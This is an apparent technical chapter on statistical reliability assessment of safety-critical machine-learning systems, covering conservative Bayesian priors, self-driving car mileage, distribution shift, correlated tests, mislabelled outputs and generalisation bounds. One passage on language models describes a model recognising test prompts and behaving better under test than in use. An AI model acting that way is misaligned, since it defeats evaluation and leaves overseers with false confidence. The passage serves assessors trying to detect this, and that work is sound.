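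The assessor has put a share θ of the prior at or below ε. Because (1 − p)ⁿ falls as p rises, this share contributes least to A if all of it sits exactly at ε, where it contributes θ(1 − ε)ⁿ. The remaining 1 − θ lies somewhere above ε. Any of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior leaves that gap empty. Above b, the systems most likely to survive the tests are those that only just miss the claim, so the worst prior puts the whole remainder immediately above b, where it contributes (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ. The result is

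confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

In effect, the assessor has to decide between a system that just meets the goal and one that just misses the claim. The formula is easier to read as odds:

posterior odds = θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − b))ⁿ.

Suppose the goal is 1 in 100,000, the claim is 1 in 10,000 and the target confidence is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at θ = 0.5 has even odds, so the tests must multiply them by 19. An assessor who starts at θ = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so the tests need only multiply them by about 2.1.

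| Prior confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000 | Passes needed for 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The conservative method needs fewer tests than the frequentist count of 29,956 only if θ is above about 56%. A stricter goal helps little. At θ = 0.9, an assessor with 90% confidence that the system is perfect (ε = 0) would still need 7,500 passes, and that confidence is much harder to defend. But the goal has to be clearly stricter than the claim, because the number of tests grows without limit as ε approaches b. No amount of testing supports a claim stricter than ε, because the worst prior gives no probability to systems better than ε.

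A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the worst prior for the average failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an overly optimistic result.

### Where 90% could come from

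A θ of 0.9 means that about nine in ten systems with evidence of this quality would meet the goal. To estimate θ, Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor find the share of past systems that passed similar verification and then proved free of safety faults over long use, and lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data.

This would take a lot of earlier evidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, an assessor would need 29 comparable systems, all meeting the goal, to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such systems meet it. Each system would need about 300,000 demands without failure to show that it meets a goal of one failure in 100,000 demands. Few if any learned components are likely to have such a record from comparable systems.

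Zhao and colleagues therefore hope to rely on safety subsystems that contain no learning and do something simple, such as stopping the vehicle, which engineers can verify in the ordinary way. This approach helps only partly for a system like SMIRK. Evidence about its hand-written rules could support a strong prior on ghost braking, but none of those rules makes the car brake for a pedestrian whom the network has missed.

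The other source is expert judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal elicitation, in which experts study the test and verification results and then state probabilities under a set protocol. NUREG-1150, a large American study of nuclear risk, did this for quantities that lacked data. A protocol lets others inspect the judgement but can't make the judgement correct. If experts still disagree, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each defensible value. In the braking example, lowering the value from 90% to 80% doubles the testing needed.

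Past failures are also a reason for modest priors. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes two systems that went into service after expensive development and checking. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the control system of the first Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket. In their 2019 study of self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues wrote that supporting strong enough priors "remains an unsolved problem".

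### Self-driving cars, with and without a death

In their two studies, Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assume that each mile carries the same small chance of a fatal event, independently of every other mile, and that neither the car nor the roads change. They defend this as a first approximation, arguing that a fixed safety subsystem could keep the overall rate steady while the learned parts change.

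In their example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets this goal needs the 69 million death-free miles mentioned earlier to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs the 476 million.

A death greatly increases the mileage the car needs. With k deaths in n miles, the likelihood becomes p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), which is close to zero for a car that hardly ever kills anyone. The worst prior therefore places the favourable 90% on the safest car that the assessor considers possible, for which a death would be extremely unlikely. Zhao and colleagues set that car's rate at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since tyres and engines can fail even if the driving software is perfect. This lower limit has no effect when there are no deaths. But if the car reaches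 its 69 million miles and then kills someone, it needs about 1.56 billion miles in total to get back to 95% confidence by their formula, compared with 435 million by the frequentist bound for one death.

That figure depends heavily on a limit nobody can measure. Raising the limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² cuts the total to about 920 million miles. Zhao and colleagues also consider a fleet with 43 deaths whose maker claims a rate 20% below that of human drivers. Supporting that claim would take 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. They defend such numbers as being in the interest of public safety, but after the first death much of the result reflects how safe the assessor assumed a car could be.

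### What a failure log leaves out

Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study concerns a monitor that checks each move a self-driving car plans and either allows or blocks it. The monitor can raise a false alarm, with probability P, or miss a danger, with probability Q, and the claim is a bound on P + Q. Some logs record only that the monitor was wrong. Finding out which error it made can take a lot of work, because once the car has braked, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise and have to simulate it.

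While the record contains no failures, a coarse log loses no useful information, and all versions of the calculation agree. Now suppose the log records one failure and identifies it as a false alarm. The assessor's prior sets a minimum for the total P + Q but not for each error separately, so it permits a good monitor that never raises false alarms and errs only by missing dangers. The worst prior puts the whole favourable 90% on that monitor. Since that monitor could not have produced the false alarm, Bayes' rule multiplies the 90% by zero. All remaining belief is in monitors that fail too often, and no later run of successes can raise the probability of a good monitor above zero.

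With the coarse log, the same assessor knows only that some failure occurred. Any monitor the prior allows could have produced one, so the assessor's confidence drops and then recovers as successes accumulate. The assessor ends up more confident with less information, which is why Salako and Muhammad call such conclusions dangerously optimistic.

One false alarm no longer leaves confidence at zero permanently if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each kind of error. Pedestrian detectors have repeatedly made both kinds in benchmarks, which is some evidence for a tiny minimum. Salako and Muhammad try 10⁻¹⁵ for each. If the failure comes after about 900 billion clean classifications, an assessor using the detailed log then needs some ten trillion more to restore confidence, about a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. By Salako and Muhammad's formulas, the gap is only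 about a fifth if the failure comes after a billion clean classifications.

They also offer a remedy for teams that have only a coarse log. The assessor should work out the confidence that would follow from each possible breakdown of the failures and report the lowest. For two unlabelled failures, the possible breakdowns are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. The confidence calculated from the coarse log is a weighted average of these results, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

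### Deploying a few at a time

Assurance often doesn't need to cover a system's whole life from the first day. A regulator may only want to know whether 20 vehicles can run safely for the next six months. If they do, that record helps to justify a larger fleet for the following period. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how fast such a fleet may grow.

In their simplest version, θ is the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults at all, so that ε = 0. After s demands without a mishap, the probability of getting through another t is at least

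[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(s+t)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^s],

where q is whichever failure probability makes the expression smallest. For practical purposes the answer depends only on θ and on the ratio of t to s. With θ = 0.92, an assessor can be 95% confident of no mishap over five times as much operation as the system has already completed. With θ = 0.82 the period equals past operation, and with θ = 0.5 it is a fifth of it. Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer needed a past record 19 times as long as the future period.

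For a fixed fleet with θ = 0.92, two months without mishaps cover the next ten. This safe period is shorter for a growing fleet. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a year without mishaps covers only about the next 17 months. In another example, the factory quadruples its output after five years, which cuts the safe period from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the period doesn't recover until year eight. A manufacturer who finds such a dip too risky can increase output in stages.

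Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, interpret aircraft certification similarly. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, while testing before certification might amount to 1,000, far too few to support a claim about the whole lifetime. Combined with confidence from the development process, those tests may be enough to support a claim about a small fleet's first six months of operation. The record from those months then supports a claim about the next six.

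The method suits simple vehicles in controlled places, such as a lorry in a mine, where a high probability of having no faults is conceivable. Nobody could claim that for a car in city traffic. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation in which the assessor is fairly sure that the failure probability is very low, rather than zero, but it holds only for a short early period. Under the basic method, a single mishap removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe car should have no serious accidents, but it makes the method useless for a large fleet, which is bound to have some eventually.

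### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Bootstrapping also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers of self-driving cars update their software all the time. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles cover several versions. After an update, engineers can count all the old miles only if they assume that the update did no harm, but discarding those miles would waste most of the evidence.

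Zhao and colleagues add one more number, the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old. They use the same model for a move to a new city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed under its 90% prior. If φ is 100%, those miles count in full and the new version needs none. If φ is 99%, it needs 19 million miles, and if φ is 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did.

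The last figure is so extreme because the worst prior assigns the 20% of doubt to the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the update ruined it. Miles driven by the old version make that possibility more likely relative to the others, because a nearly perfect car is the most likely to have a clean record. Only miles driven by the new version can rule it out. The new version also has no 90% prior of its own. A team that had verified it as thoroughly as the first could assess it afresh, with 69 million miles.

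Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give both situations a prior. In their example, an unchanged car has driven through a city in winter and now faces summer. The assessor is 80% sure that it fails in at most 1 of 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% sure (φ) that summer is no worse, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. For a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios, they find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds little. They leave software changes for future work. φ would be harder to justify for a retrained network than for a change of season, because the assessor couldn't use weather statistics to judge whether retraining made the network worse.

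### How much of the work the prior does

An obvious objection is that the prior largely determines the conclusion before any tests are run. In the braking example with θ = 0.9, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and 8,300 encounters only double them. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests at all. A developer under pressure has a strong incentive to find 90% plausible, and many practitioners distrust subjective inputs of any kind.

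If someone wants assurance about far more operation than anyone has observed, most of the confidence has to come from before the observation, whatever the method. Researchers in this field largely accept this. Bishop and colleagues say their method "does not create evidence out of thin air", and Salako and Muhammad concede in their 2025 paper that claims of extreme reliability will need partial priors that "strongly influence the inference".

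They reply that the prior belief exists anyway. Nobody puts a car on a public road without thinking it reasonably safe, and aviation regulators who accept evidence of good development practice in place of failure statistics rely on a similar belief without giving it a number. Writing down θ at least lets others challenge it. A Beta prior contains the same kind of judgement, along with many others the assessor never examined.

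Leaving the doubt out can be badly misleading too. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and who believes that if this is wrong the figure is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

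which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt, so proving an even smaller failure rate with the same confidence would achieve nothing. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims have turned out wrong, and by how much. Such data would also be the best basis for choosing θ.

Until somebody collects them, the formula is probably most useful in reverse, to work out how confident an assessor must already have been that the system meets its goal. For the braking claim to reach 95% after 10,000 clean encounters, the assessor must have started at 89% or more. The required starting confidence falls to 76% after 20,000 clean encounters, 56% after 30,000 and 17% after 50,000, so with enough clean encounters even an assessor who doubted the system at first would have to accept the claim.

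## When test results carry over to real use

A count of clean encounters supports a claim only if the tests were a fair trial of the system. The failure rate in a test set predicts the failure rate in use under five conditions:

- The tests follow the operational profile, so each situation comes up in testing as often as it does in use.
- The tests are independent, so the result of one says nothing about the result of the next once the failure probability is known.
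- Whoever judges the outputs judges them correctly.
- The system in use is the same one that the team tested.
- Nobody has used the test set to train, tune or choose the system.

A larger test set rarely makes up for a broken condition. It usually just gives a tighter bound around the wrong number.

### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 1% of encounters happen at night, its overall failure probability is

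0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199,

or about 1 in 5,000. Now a taxi company buys the car and drives it at night for a fifth of its encounters. The failure probability becomes

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208,

or about 1 in 480. It has risen tenfold, although the detector is the same. A difference like this between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift.

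A team that recorded the time of day for each test can reweight its results to match the new mix. In an example from Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses nine cats for every dog measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses nine dogs for every cat measures 86%. If both reweight their results to Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, they get 90.7%, the correct accuracy for photos taken there.

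Reweighting can make the estimate less certain, though. If the team ran 30,000 tests with the old mix, only 300 of them took place at night, with about three failures. At 95% confidence, the night-time failure rate could be as high as 2.6%. The taxi company's overall rate could then be as high as 1 in 190, and nearly all the evidence about it comes from those 300 tests. The team never tested in snow, so it has no snow results to reweight. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during use may limit the damage, but the failure rate in snow would still be unknown.

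### Finding out how a system will be used

A team has to know the operational profile to draw tests from it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers of learned components to show that their data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs, but sets no numerical threshold. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests basing the prescribed distribution on real-world data if possible, then on data from a representative simulation, then on a physically plausible assumption, and finally on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, it recommends marking the parameter as undefined.

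The next step is to compare the test data with that distribution. Stefani and colleagues rejected the usual chi-squared test as unsuitable for large data sets, in which even trivial differences become statistically significant. One of the measures they adopted instead is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P is the expected share of each condition and Q its share in the test data. They propose, as guidance only, to call a value below 0.05 excellent and a value of 0.5 or more a fail.

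A low divergence does not guarantee that the failure rate in tests will hold in use. It measures how much the mix of conditions differs between the two, and does not depend on where the system fails. If 1% of the detector's tests take place at night but 5% of real encounters do, the divergence is 0.041, which counts as excellent. Yet the failure probability in use is about 1 in 1,700, three times the rate in the tests.

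Stefani and colleagues also check one parameter at a time, not the joint distribution. A data set can therefore have the right share of rain and the right share of darkness but no rainy nights. They treat coverage of such combinations as a separate step, but covering a combination does not establish how often it occurs.

A log of actual use is better evidence, though a short log leaves the profile uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language models, handles this by working with a whole set of priors that share a total weight s. If m of M logged demands belong to some category, the expected share of that category lies between

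m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s).

With one night trip in a log of 100 and s = 2, the night share lies between 1.0% and 2.9%. The detector's failure probability then lies between about 1 in 5,100 and 1 in 2,600, even if both of its failure rates are known exactly. With 100 night trips in 10,000 and the same s, the range for the night share narrows to between 1.00% and 1.02%.

An operational design domain cannot replace an operational profile. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) derive a domain automatically from recorded data. They first merge near-identical records, so how often the system met a condition does not affect the domain. The domain specifies which conditions are permitted, but not how much of the system's use each will make up.

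### Adding up small cells

The day-and-night calculation has two categories. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend it to thousands of small cells. If wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the classifier's failure rate within that cell, the overall failure probability is

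p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ.

They demonstrate the method on points in a unit square, which a classifier has to sort into classes.

First they divide the square into cells. Every input in a cell should have the same correct label, so the cells have to be smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different labels, which is 0.004013. They choose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.

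Then they estimate each wᵢ with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump on every data point and adds them up. The estimate assumes that the data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues note that training data often do not, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples of each class.

To estimate pᵢ, they draw random points within the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. This requires a correct label for the cell. If all the data in the cell have the same label, they use that label. If the labels differ, they cautiously set the cell's failure rate to 1. If the cell is empty, they take a majority vote of the classifier's own answers.

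Finally, they multiply, add up, and combine the variances of all the estimates into an upper confidence bound. They tried the method on three artificial data sets.

| Data set | Error on an ordinary test set | Cell-based failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues take the low failure rates within the cells as a sign that the classifiers are robust. But the rates may be low because the method treats the classifier's usual answer in an empty cell as correct, so a region where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as one where it is always right. If the test points follow the profile, the ordinary test error already estimates the same failure probability, and the two columns should roughly agree. The gap between them is widest, almost tenfold, where the training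 data are sparse.

The published confidence bound for the demonstration also looks too tight. It is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, but the paper's formula gives a bound of 0.88% with the listed variance of 0.000004. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

### Why images are harder

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would produce 2^196,608 cells, a figure with more than 59,000 digits. Hardly any of those cells contain an image that a camera could take, and no data set could show how often each cell occurs.

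Dong and colleagues therefore compress images first. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, reduces each image to eight or sixteen numbers. They estimate the profile in this compressed space, turn points from it back into images, and test the classifier on small random changes to each one. This is practical only for a sample of images, since each takes nearly seven seconds in one of their experiments.

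Each shortcut adds an assumption. The confidence bound now accounts only for the sampling of images, not for errors in the estimated profile and failure rates. The changes to the images are noise on individual pixels, whereas dusk or a dirty lens alters the whole image. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that real variation may follow a different distribution. They also list learning the profile from sparse data and finding the correct labels among the open problems.

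The method was applied to two robots. One, a simulated underwater vehicle, had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. Training its detector on deliberately perturbed images lowered the estimated failure probability. The other, a real wheeled robot, read five kinds of traffic sign. The same training cut its detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and, according to the estimates, could make the detector less reliable overall. The method can therefore help engineers choose between two versions of a detector. Before trusting its absolute numbers, they would also need to compare them with failure counts from real use, which these two studies do not report.

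### Fewer, larger categories

Two proposals from 2026 divide the inputs by conditions that people can name, such as weather and time of day. One models how often each condition occurs, and the other measures how well the system performs in each.

Wiesbrock models the frequencies, using driverless trains as the example. An engineer lists what a train may meet, including track types, signals, weather and people, and states how common each option is. The engineer also describes how the options depend on one another, such as how temperature varies with the season. Algorithms complete the description into a joint probability distribution, so the engineer doesn't have to fill in a table of conditional probabilities for every combination, which would be unmanageable for a whole railway. A team can draw test cases from the finished model or use it to reweight old test results.

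Ideally, the engineer keeps dividing categories until the failure rate is the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model of the profile is still better than none.

The second proposal, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), uses a component's record of successes and failures to keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each situation. Ideally, this record is collected while the component runs without controlling anything. Herd and colleagues tested the method using an object detector and 10,000 images from a driving data set.

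| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk was 25%, much lower than the overall 65%. The 25% is very uncertain because it is based on only 22 people, but even a generous count of 5 detections out of 22 is well below 65%.

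Herd and colleagues then combined the separate estimates into a new overall figure, which is again 65% because they weighted the situations by their frequency in the same images. Its uncertainty, however, is about 21 times as large on their scale. Uncertainty on that scale is inversely proportional to the amount of evidence, so the 24,650 people provide only as much evidence as about 1,150 would in a simple pooled estimate. A confidence interval would be four to five times as wide.

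The two methods complement each other, since a model like Wiesbrock's could supply the frequencies CUBICS uses to weight its estimates. Even if all these numbers are right, an average can be acceptable while the miss rate for one group is too high. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must miss no more than 1 person in 100 million. A detector that misses 1 in 10 billion light-skinned people and 2 in 100 million dark-skinned people roughly meets this limit on average if the two groups are equally large. Wiesbrock therefore argues that the limit must hold for each group separately.

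Both methods run short of data as the number of categories grows. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 situations, and twenty make over a million. Wiesbrock's shortcut reduces the work of specifying frequencies, but the failure rate in each situation still has to come from tests. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that CUBICS assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and never discounts old evidence, so its estimates may become overconfident if the detector's performance drifts. They also acknowledge that it can't account for situations nobody thought to define.

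### Tests that resemble one another

CUBICS counts each person as an independent test, even when several appear in the same image. Assuming independence is a much bigger problem with video. Suppose a team tests a detector on 30,000 frames, taken from 100 clips of 300 frames each. Misses in neighbouring frames are likely to be correlated, as with SMIRK's images.

If ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames in the same clip, and m is the number of frames per clip, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise failure rate is

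n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 30,000 / 150.5, or about 200. A test record with no failures would then support an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.01% for 30,000 independent tests. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures. A safer method is to treat each clip as one test. A hundred clips without a failure show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such clips contain one, however many frames each clip is cut into.

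Correlation is often harder to see than this. A car can spend a long time in conditions it handles badly, or one failure can leave the software in a corrupted state that causes the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work out what happens when an assessor only suspects such correlation.

Besides the failure probability, their model uses the probability that a test fails given that the previous test failed. If the two probabilities are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is larger, both failures and successes tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with failure probability b has a probability of 1 − b of passing all of them, however many there are.

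As in the conservative method described earlier, the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is below b. The assessor also has a small doubt d, the probability that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior assigns this doubt to a system that just misses the claim and whose tests all turn out alike. After n passes, the confidence in the claim is approximately

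θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)ⁿ + d(1 − b)].

Every term except the last shrinks as n grows. The table shows the effect for θ = 75%, ε = 1 in 100,000 and b = 1 in 10,000.

| Passes | Confidence with no doubt | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

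Past a certain point, more passed tests lower the assessor's confidence. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent tests. After a million passes, the assessor therefore has to take other explanations more seriously, such as tests that were too easy or a checking procedure that missed failures.

The collapse in confidence comes partly from the worst prior, which assumes that a good system is no better than ε. If the system might have no faults, so that ε = 0, confidence no longer falls. In this example it would level off at about 98.7%, and further tests could not raise it because they can't distinguish a perfect system from one whose test results are perfectly correlated. A few early failures can even help the assessor, since they show that the tests do not all turn out alike.

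Even a tiny doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system that cannot be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. If there is no doubt about independence, the 99% confidence bound on its failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. With a doubt of about a third of one percent, the bound is 1 in 10. The change is abrupt. By their formula, a doubt of a quarter of one percent would raise the bound only to about 8 in 100,000. An assessor would need remarkable judgement to tell these two doubts apart, so it is better to look for evidence that the tests are independent than to refine the estimate of doubt.

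### Wrong labels

A clean record is also weaker evidence if some failures go unnoticed. If the people or programs that judge the outputs miss half the failures, the true bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one.

The opposite mistake, marking a correct output as a failure, is easier to correct. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 tests, and the judges wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 correct outputs as failures. In 30,000 tests, the team will see about 33 reported failures, of which about three are real. It can check all 33 by hand, but it is unlikely to recheck the other 29,967 outputs for failures the judges missed. Rechecking a random sample of those outputs would reveal a common kind of oversight, but probably not a rare one.

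The risk is greatest when a similar model supplies the labels, since it may make the same mistakes as the system under test. The majority votes in Dong and colleagues' empty cells are an extreme case, because the classifier's own predictions supply the labels it is tested against.

### Reused tests and retrained networks

A test set loses value when a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a braking system, each with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, and tests each in 2,995 encounters. Each version has a 5% chance of recording no failures. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 records no failures is 64%. If the team reports only a version with no failures and claims "95% confidence", it badly overstates its evidence.

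If the team fixes the 20 versions in advance, it can correct for this by testing each at 99.75% confidence, which takes 5,989 encounters per version. If developers instead study the failures and adjust the next version to avoid them, no such simple correction exists. The test set then becomes part of the training process, so the team needs new tests for its final claim.

Another reason a system's earlier record no longer applies after retraining is that retraining can change which inputs the system gets wrong. An engineer who repairs a conventional program can often identify the lines that changed and what depends on them. Retraining may shift millions of parameters slightly, so a network that has learned to recognise a child it once missed may now miss a cyclist it used to detect.

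Suppose the braking system fails in encounter 2,000 of a planned 2,995. The team retrains it and completes the remaining 995 encounters without a failure. Only those 995 count for the new version, and they support a bound of 0.3%, three times the intended limit. Salako and Zhao write that engineers working on nuclear protection systems also repair the software after a failure and resume testing with a new sequence of demands. To count any of the old passes, the team needs a separate argument that the new version is no worse than the old one, such as the Bayesian argument described earlier.

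### Language models and their tests

The situations in which people will use a language model are hard to list. The model's operational profile has to cover the users' aims, languages and expertise, the earlier conversation, the documents they supply, and much else. Zhao warns that a public test set is only a proxy for this profile unless someone establishes how the test set relates to actual use. Even a company's own records are incomplete, because important groups of tasks may be rare, privacy limits what the company can use, and the feedback it records may be selective.

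Lacking usage data, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its profiles from four public benchmarks and weights each subject area by its number of questions, which may not match how often users ask about it. This is enough to demonstrate the mathematics, but not to support a claim about any real group of users.

Test questions also come in clusters, much like video frames. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. If a test has 1,000 questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, it measures accuracy about as precisely as 270 independent questions would. Asking each question several times shows how much the model's answers vary, but it does not solve this problem because it adds no new passages.

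Unlike a conventional braking system, a language model may detect from the wording or setting of a prompt that it is being tested, and behave differently. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts that it classifies as tests and on 1 in 100 that it doesn't. If it classifies 90% of test prompts and 1% of real requests as tests, it will fail about once in 920 tests and once in 101 real requests. Testing would then underestimate the real failure rate by a factor of about nine, even if the test prompts perfectly matched the topics and languages of real use.

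More tests of the same kind do not help, as Salako and Zhao's calculation shows. A model that recognises every test and behaves well during it will pass them all, however often it fails in use. If an assessor starts out 80% sure that a model never fails in a certain way, and sees a 5% chance that it does fail that way in use but recognises every test, no number of clean tests can raise the assessor's confidence that the model never fails that way above about 94%.

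The assessor needs evidence gathered under conditions that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. The most direct source is a random sample of the model's answers to real users, judged afterwards. This sample also reflects those users' operational profile, so nobody has to estimate the profile separately, but a team can collect it only once people are relying on the model.

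## Guarantees from learning theory

The bounds so far come from tests that play no part in training. Labelled data are expensive, though, and every example a team holds back for testing is one it can't train on. Learning theory, the study of when a model fitted to examples will also work on new ones, offers a way to use the training data themselves as evidence. Its central result is the generalisation bound, which has the form

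true error ≤ training error + margin.

The bound on the model's true error holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the training examples. The true error is the share of outputs the model will get wrong in use, which is the probability of failure per demand if every wrong output counts as a failure. The margin that the bound adds to the training error shrinks as the training set grows. In the classical versions, it grows with the complexity of the models that training could have produced.

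### The simplest case

Suppose a team will choose one of M classifiers, which it lists before seeing any data. For any single classifier on the list, the training error is an average over n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its true value. The probability that the training error is more than ε below the true error is at most

e^(−2nε²).

The team can't apply this directly to the classifier it picks, because it picked that one for its low training error, which may be partly luck. But whichever it picks is on the list. The chance that at least one of the M classifiers looks better than it is by more than ε is at most the sum of the M separate chances, or M · e^(−2nε²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ, the permitted chance of error, and solving for ε gives the margin:

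ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margins are as follows.

| Classifiers on the list | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 1 million | 2.9 |
| 2^32,000 | 105 |

Because only the logarithm of M counts, going from a thousand classifiers to a million adds just 0.7 points.

The bound is much tighter for a classifier that makes no training errors. Combining the union bound with the zero-failure formula limits its true error to about (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n. For M = 1,000 classifiers and n = 10,000 examples, the limit is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. When M = 1, the formula reduces to the rule of three. A team that tests 20 braking systems and reports the best needs the correction for M = 20.

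### Why large networks break the bound

The last row of the table describes a tiny neural network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each. Those weights can be set in 2^32,000 ways, which makes the bound at least 105%. This is worthless, because no error rate can exceed 100%. For a network with a million such weights, reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 111 billion examples.

Counting settings is crude, since many of them produce nearly the same network. The classical refinement is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. If d is the VC dimension, a standard form of the margin is

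√((d · (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n).

EASA, the European aviation regulator, gives a slightly simpler version in its guidance. When d is one million, the margin is 130 percentage points with a million examples and 63 with ten million. Reducing it to one point takes about 135 billion examples, so the refinement doesn't help here. For common networks, d is roughly as large as the number of weights, or larger.

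Both measures depend on what the family of models could do, regardless of which model training produced. A large network can often memorise its training set even when the labels are random. The family therefore contains networks that fit the training set perfectly but are useless on new inputs, and a bound based on the family alone has to allow for training having produced one of them.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

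Bounds became informative for large networks when researchers stopped treating all the networks in a family alike. Before seeing the data, a team can give each network h a share P(h) of the permitted error δ, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. The union bound still works, and the margin for h becomes

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

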